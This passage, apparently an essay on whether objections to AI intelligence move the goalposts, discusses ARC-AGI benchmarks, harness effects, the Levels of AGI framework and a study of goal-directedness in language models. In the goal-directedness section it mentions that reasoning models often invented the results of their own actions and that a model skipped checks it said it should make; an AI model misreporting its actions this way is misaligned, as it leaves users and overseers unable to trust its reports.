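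A criterion proposed after the fact can still be right. Pfungst explained how Clever Hans answered arithmetic problems only after the horse had become famous, but the explanation predicted when Hans would fail. Stating a criterion in advance matters most when there is no such prediction to check. Wounded pride can also lead someone to a true conclusion, so passing or failing these tests is evidence about whether a revision is correct but doesn't prove it either way.

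| Claim | Stated beforehand? | Applies equally to humans? | Predicts a further failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at chess doesn't show general intelligence | By some people | Yes | Yes, correctly |
| Holding a conversation doesn't show intelligence | Yes | Block's version does | Some versions do |
| Intelligence is an ability to achieve goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing is intelligent without goals of its own | By some people | Yes, but every human passes | Only if the critic adds one |

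The revision after Deep Blue holds up well. Some people had already discounted chess programs by 1991, though Hofstadter had expected the opposite. It is consistent to call Kasparov a deep thinker and deny that Deep Blue thinks, because they played the same game in different ways. Nobody can search as fast as Deep Blue did, so Kasparov must have been choosing his moves by some other method. And if Deep Blue won only by searching chess positions, it should have been useless at everything else, which it was.

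The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?* suggests that people can perhaps dismiss chess as a narrow skill, like memorising the digits of pi, but that language in general is harder to dismiss this way. But critics who doubted that conversation was enough said so early. In *Can Machines Think?*, a 1952 article, the philosopher Wolfe Mays remarked that if a machine seemed to express private experiences, we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. He also cited Descartes and John Locke for the point that people would be reluctant to attribute conscious thought even to a parrot that argued like a man.

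Mays added that we would still attribute some mental life to a human of very low intelligence. That may be true, but as a criterion for intelligence it would fail the second test, because the verdict would depend on who is talking rather than on what they can do. Block's argument passes because someone who knows no Chinese but has memorised suitable replies gets no more credit for understanding the conversation than the machine does.

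If language models only repeat what people have already thought, they should fail at problems that nobody has solved. Roitblat predicted this in 2025 about what psychologists call insight problems, which become easy once someone sees them in the right way. One example is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed.

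Thirty-one dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Each domino covers one dark square and one light square, but opposite corners are the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Roitblat wrote that models could repeat solutions like this one from the internet, but could not solve an insight problem whose answer nobody knew.

This prediction was fair because people could check it, but it has held up poorly. Within two years, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and, with a mathematician's guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Roitblat was writing about earlier models, and might say that a 17-million-line proof looks more like blind search than insight. But blindly trying every proof of that length would take even longer than checking all the conversations in Block's machine.

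People had good reasons to stop treating a short conversation as proof of intelligence. But a system that can converse may still be intelligent, just as Kasparov was intelligent even though chess turned out to be a poor test of intelligence.

### Whether the demand for agency is new

McCarthy's definition of intelligence and Legg and Hutter's both mention goals, and both were in print by 2007, fifteen years before ChatGPT, so the goal requirement was not invented to exclude language models. Both definitions apply equally to people, and they lead to checkable predictions, since a system that scores badly should fail to achieve goals in some range of situations.

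But both require only an ability to achieve goals, so citing them doesn't show that the stronger demand, for goals of one's own, is old. Sutton can point to his work from 2003. Other critics need evidence from their own records, because his consistency doesn't show that they haven't moved the goalposts.

Roitblat, for example, holds that current models lack the autonomy needed for general intelligence, because people choose the problems and put them into a form that a machine can handle. Roitblat supports this with a 1958 speech in which Herbert Simon forecast that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Human minds also find and frame problems, so the demand for autonomy has some basis in that forecast, although Simon didn't say that the machine had to choose its own problems. The demand seems more like a clarification of the original goal than a new one.

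Olle Häggström's colleague has a weaker case. Just after AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the colleague asked it for a question of equal importance. Very few mathematicians have posed such a question, so this criterion would deny creativity to nearly everyone. If a human had found the proof, few people would have refused to call that person creative because Riemann had thought of the question.

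Turing had proposed a more reasonable criterion in a 1951 broadcast, in answer to Ada Lovelace's objection that machines cannot originate anything. He would be inclined to credit a machine with originating anything interesting it did that its programmers had not anticipated. He compared this to a teacher's pleasure when a pupil does something that nobody explicitly taught them.

Every human meets the broader demand that an intelligent being have at least some goals. The demand is therefore fair, but we can't use humans to test whether intelligence requires goals, because there are no humans without goals to examine. The demand also predicts nothing by itself. If two systems did equally well at every task and only one had goals, someone who defined intelligence as requiring goals would call only that one intelligent, and no further test could prove them wrong.

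Critics who say that intelligence requires goals can make this requirement testable by predicting what a system without goals will be unable to do. They might predict that it will give up when its first plan fails, miss which problems are worth solving, or stop improving once its training ends. If all of these predictions turned out to be false for a system without goals, the critics would have to drop the requirement or admit that it was only a decision about how to use the word "intelligence".

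Anyone who says an agent's initiative doesn't count would also need to be careful about why. OpenAI designed Dots to look for ways to help before anyone asks, so a critic might say that the initiative is really OpenAI's. But evolution and upbringing gave people their initiative too, and on Block's view what our parents helped produce is still ours. The critic would need to name a difference that shows up in behaviour, such as whether a Dot can tell when a task it has started is no longer worth finishing.

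## What the dispute changes in AI testing

Critics might predict that a system without goals will give up when its first plan fails. One way to test this is to put the system somewhere unfamiliar, tell it almost nothing and count how many moves it needs to succeed. ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does roughly this. The foundation previously tested AI with non-interactive puzzles.

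### From puzzles to games

François Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, different for every puzzle, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has two attempts to apply that rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), solving the puzzles takes no knowledge beyond what children typically acquire before the age of four, such as what counts as an object.

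ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, many of which have several steps. People took an average of about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in the first version and 300 seconds in the second. The foundation says that humans can solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, but it means only that at least two people solved each one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average test-taker scored 60%.

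By February 2026 the best models scored over 96% on the first version and about 85% on the second. Training on similar puzzles may explain part of these scores. The foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as numbers, without mentioning colours, but the model's reasoning still included "Green (3)", the correct colour for 3 in these puzzles. Chollet and colleagues conclude that its training data contained a lot of ARC material.

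The ARC Prize Foundation changed the format of its benchmark for the third version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the target as "agentic intelligence", which it divides into four components.

| Component | What the player has to do |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Get information by acting, since nobody provides it |
| Modelling | Work out how the game behaves, well enough to predict what will happen |
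| Goal-setting | Identify which situations are worth aiming for |
| Planning and execution | Find a series of actions that leads there, and change it when something unexpected happens |

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, words or familiar symbols. In one game, the player carries a shape that has to match a target. Touching certain markers rotates the shape or changes its colour, and moving uses up energy. Players have to discover all of this, including the goal.

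Of the 135 games, 110 are private so that developers can't train on them. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of the ten finished.

### Whose goal it is

Goal-setting sounds like the ability Richard Sutton thinks language models lack. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the player must decide what to aim for based partly on "its own intrinsic drive". But the foundation's instructions to the models include "Your goal is to win." So the testers supply the goal, and the player works out what counts as winning.

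A system taking ARC-AGI-3 is in the same position as someone who sits down at an unfamiliar card game and is told only to win. Working out what counts as winning takes intelligence, but it doesn't require caring about the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later described this component more modestly, as identifying target states "with only sparse rewards". A high score is good evidence that a system can find and pursue a goal inside a game, but it provides little evidence about whether the system has goals of its own.

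The games therefore bear mainly on the testing claim, that intelligence can only be measured properly by letting a system act.

### How the scoring works

A player's score depends on how many actions it uses, because a player that understands a game needs fewer of them than one that tries things at random. For each level:

**level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²**

The human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, the AI scores (20 ÷ 40)² = 0.25. Without squaring, it would score 0.5, which the foundation considers too generous.

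Several further rules apply:

- The ratio inside the brackets can't exceed 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut doesn't dominate the result. The formula then squares it, which makes the highest possible level score about 1.32, although the paper's text gives it as 115%.
- Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last has a weight of 5/15.
- A player's score for a game can't exceed the total weight of the levels it completed. Finishing four levels out of five gives at most 10/15, or 67%.
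- The foundation stops an AI that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

The table shows an invented game in which the human baseline is 20 actions on every level.

| Level | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.32 | 1/15 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.00 | 2/15 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.25 | 3/15 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.04 | 4/15 | 0.011 |
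| 5 | Not finished | 0 | 5/15 | 0 |
| **Game score** | | | | **0.28** |

The final score is the average over all the games. An AI that finished every level but took three times as many actions as people would score only 11%, so a low score doesn't always mean that the AI failed to finish. A score below 1% nearly always does, since finishing just the first level of every five-level game at human speed would score 6.7%.

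The score counts only actions in the game, however long a player thinks between them, so the test measures how much experience a system needs rather than how much computation.

### The results

When the foundation released the games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of the four models it listed, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Two newer models did no better than Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

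ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of those two models to find out why they failed. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but didn't infer that it could combine them to reproduce a pattern. In another, it finished the first level in 37 actions on the false theory that clicking teleported its character, then applied the same theory to the second level and got stuck. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout. ARC Prize says that the games measure "agent autonomy", but the models kept trying to win, and these were mostly failures to understand the game.

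GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. In another run with those features, it scored 98.6% and took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or around $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

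ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing far more actions than people, even in games it solved. It now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

The testing claim gains some support from comparing the games with the puzzles. The table uses the figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
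|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

On the puzzles, the three models are nearly equal, with Sol slightly ahead of Opus 5. On the games, their scores differ widely, and Opus 5 is well ahead of Sol. So letting the models act revealed a difference that the puzzles had not. But the models scored close to the maximum on the puzzles and had probably trained on similar ones, so a new, harder written test might have separated them too. The comparison also isn't quite fair to the other two models, because OpenAI mentions using its own harness only for Astra.

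### A model, or a model with its memory

Both of Astra's scores come from the same model, run with different harnesses. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
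|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort when it had its own memory. More effort usually helped when it didn't, but even at maximum effort it did far worse than it had with memory. This suggests that the standard harness was in large part measuring how well Astra could take notes.

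ARC Prize says that the two harnesses serve different purposes. The standard one is better for comparing models because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. The higher figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the people who played the games could remember their earlier moves when choosing the next one.

In March, however, the foundation had said that its official leaderboard would not use harnesses, because a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". It now reports both scores. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since OpenAI did not design its memory features for these games. There was a good reason for the original rule. A team at Duke University built a harness after seeing a few of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the same model scored 0% with or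 without the harness.

A more general harness can also make a large difference. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe one that works like this:

1. The model writes a small program that predicts what the screen will show after each action.
2. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far and reports any wrong predictions.
3. The model looks for a plan by running the program, which uses no actions in the real game.
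4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as something unexpected happens.

On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% with Schema. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 62.3% to 96.7%. Zeng and colleagues then tested the effect of removing parts of Schema, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The model scored 72.9% with the full version. Without the fourth step's check for surprises, its score fell to 52.4% because it continued with plans that had already gone wrong.

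The public games are easier than the private ones, and the foundation warns against treating scores on them as progress towards AGI. Still, these results suggest that earlier models' low scores are weak evidence that they couldn't learn unfamiliar games. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models had the ability and needed "the right harness" to use it. One could equally argue that the harness supplied part of the ability, since deciding to stop when a prediction fails is one of the skills the games are meant to test.

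### A gap that moves by definition

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that the ARC-AGI series measures the gap between current AI and human-level AGI, and that this gap is "definitionally a moving target". Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize says it stated at launch that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". When Astra came within a tenth of a point of a full score, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI.

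There is a good case that replacing the tests is honest design. ARC Prize announced in advance that it would replace each test once AI had mastered it, so it didn't invent the rule to deny Astra a success. It also checks that people can solve every task. Each version can give a clear result, even one ARC Prize didn't expect. It had expected AI to remain inefficient, and it reported that Astra's results showed otherwise. Introducing a new test after AI passes the old one is fair, provided that nobody promised that passing the old one would prove general intelligence.

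There is also a good case that the larger claim is unfalsifiable. If AGI arrives only when nobody can create a suitable task, no test score can show that it has arrived, only that people haven't thought of such a task so far. The standard is also harsher than it sounds. Most people would find it simple to sort ARC's coloured squares, for example, and a colour-blind person couldn't do it, but that wouldn't show that the person lacks general intelligence. The foundation tries to avoid tasks that are hard for irrelevant reasons, but somebody has to judge which reasons are irrelevant.

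Future tests may fit the criterion of being easy for people even less well. ARC Prize is considering how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". A test of innovation could be easy, since ordinary people innovate in small ways, as when children make up a game. But few people could build a better version of themselves, so an AI's failure to do so would reveal nothing about tasks that are easy for people.

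The individual tests are falsifiable, but the claim that AGI has not arrived isn't until someone limits the search for new tasks. The foundation could say, for example, that it will call a model AGI if a well-funded team spends a year looking for tasks of this kind and finds none. It could also track how long each test lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one year, and ARC-AGI-3 six months. If new tests keep taking longer to invent and AI keeps mastering them sooner, Chollet's condition is close to being met, even if nobody can say exactly when it will be.

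### Rating ability and autonomy separately

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, also want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, but they propose a more practical stopping point. Once a system passes a very high share of the tasks, including the new ones, they would accept it as general enough for practical purposes. They don't say how high the share should be, except that it probably isn't 100%, since no person can do everything either.

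Shane Legg, who had earlier defined intelligence as achieving goals in a wide range of environments, co-wrote "Levels of AGI", a framework developed at Google DeepMind. It rates how well a system performs and whether it does so on a narrow set of tasks or on most intellectual ones, and it rates autonomy on a separate scale.

| Level | Performance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | A person does everything |
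| 1 | Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better | Tool: handles minor sub-tasks under a person's full control |
| 2 | Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult | Consultant: does substantial work, but only when asked |
| 3 | Expert: at least as good as the top 10% | Collaborator: works with a person as an equal |
| 4 | Virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1% | Expert: leads the work, with a person's guidance |
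| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | Agent: fully autonomous |

A system's level of ability can differ from its level of autonomy. The same language model may act as a consultant when it only answers questions and lead the work when it runs in a coding harness. Morris and colleagues say that greater ability makes higher autonomy possible, but designers can still choose less autonomy. Their definition of AGI therefore leaves autonomy out, unlike the one in OpenAI's charter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the framework for stating exactly what role autonomy plays, but notes that no procedure governs changes to its levels or tests.

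The autonomy scale describes how people and a system divide the work, not how hard the system pursues a goal. A system used as a consultant may try every possible approach to a question, while a fully autonomous agent may give up after one. The scale can also be awkward to apply. Morris and colleagues list protein folding as an example of level 4, in which the AI leads, but AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape when someone gives it a sequence, which sounds more like level 2.

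### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the pursuit of a goal separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities and resources to achieve a given goal, and calculate it like this:

**goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)**

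A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks, which are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. The table shows two invented models. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks would be 15 centimetres high on average.

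| Model | Tower its measuring ability allows | Tower it builds | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.8 cm | 16.2 cm | 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 0.67 |
| B | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 1.0 ÷ 1.0 = 1 |

Model A builds the taller tower, so a measure based only on results would rank it above model B, even though B makes better use of what it can do.

Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the task separately to find out how well a model's abilities would let it perform. For example, they asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of how tall a tower the model would build if it measured that accurately and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

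Three other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model only had to name the best arrangement. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and extracts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. In the third, it also had to measure the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

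Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, even with no more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but went ahead without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

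Encouragement made only a modest difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed. The length of the conversation didn't fully explain the shortfall either. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

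These results don't show that the models lacked goals, because the experiment covers only the goal in the instructions, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Developers may have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model pursuing either goal would measure less. The experiment also assumes that the models could see how the parts of the task fit together. If they couldn't, the low scores reflect poor planning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same worry about behavioural tests in general, so it also looks inside the model for signs of what it believes about its surroundings and what it plans to do.

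The models tested are old by now, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often invented the results of their own actions. But the method would suit ARC-AGI-3. Testers could show a model a recording of a game and ask for the rules, then give it the rules of another game and ask for a plan. If the model did both well but played badly, the problem would be in how it used those abilities.

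The foundation already separates low effort from low ability when it tests people. It excluded from its analysis the sessions of players who rushed through the games with little effort, so their bad results don't count against human ability. If a model makes little effort, its low score still counts.

### Real work as a test

A model can do well on a benchmark and still not be much use at work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how an employee of the research group Epoch AI gave AI systems parts of their job. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about some data. The article looked acceptable at first, but it had so many problems with style and facts that the employee would rather have started again. The employee estimated a 5% chance that AI would do this task well enough to use by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029.

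Another task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, got some of the article into Substack but handled the footnotes badly. The employee estimated a 10% chance that AI could do the whole task by the end of 2026, though only very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

These results don't show whether the systems lacked the necessary abilities or failed to use them. Opus 4.5 may have stopped at a weak draft that it could have improved, much as Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped after one measurement. Or it may have left the draft alone because it couldn't identify the faults. Epoch could test which explanation is right by asking the model to criticise an unattributed draft, then checking whether it fixes the same faults in its own drafts.

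Grading real work depends on the grader's taste, and a few tasks from one person's job may not represent other work. It also isn't designed to separate intelligence from knowledge, style or familiarity with what Epoch wants. That is an advantage for an employer, but ARC-AGI-3 is more informative about whether a system can learn a wholly new skill.

### What a test report should state

In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out that researchers use "agent" for systems that only call a tool, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and systems that adapt over time, although each needs a different kind of test. They recommend assessing five things separately: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. A single score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on most of these at once, so readers need to know what it measures. The table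 shows what a short report on Astra's result could include.

| What to state | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Definition | Intelligence as learning new skills with as little experience as people need |
| System tested | GPT-6 Astra with its provider's memory features (99.9%), and with only its own notes (62.7%) |
| Who supplied the goal | The testers told it to win, and it worked out how |
| Comparison with people | The median player among those who finished each level |
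| What the score leaves out | The cost of computation, and any goals outside the game |
| What success shows | It can learn small, unfamiliar games with fixed rules about as efficiently as people |
| What success doesn't show | That it is AGI, or that it wants anything |

The last two rows are most useful if testers write them before seeing the result, because then nobody can accuse them of choosing an interpretation to fit it.

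They should also say what failure would show. When Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% in March, it might have lacked the ability to understand the games, the ability to keep track of them, or the tendency to keep experimenting. Running it again in a different harness is an easy way to narrow down the cause. In the game where the Duke harness raised its score from 0% to 97.1%, the model could clearly play once it had a suitable strategy and memory. In the game where it scored 0% both times, the score doesn't show what was missing.
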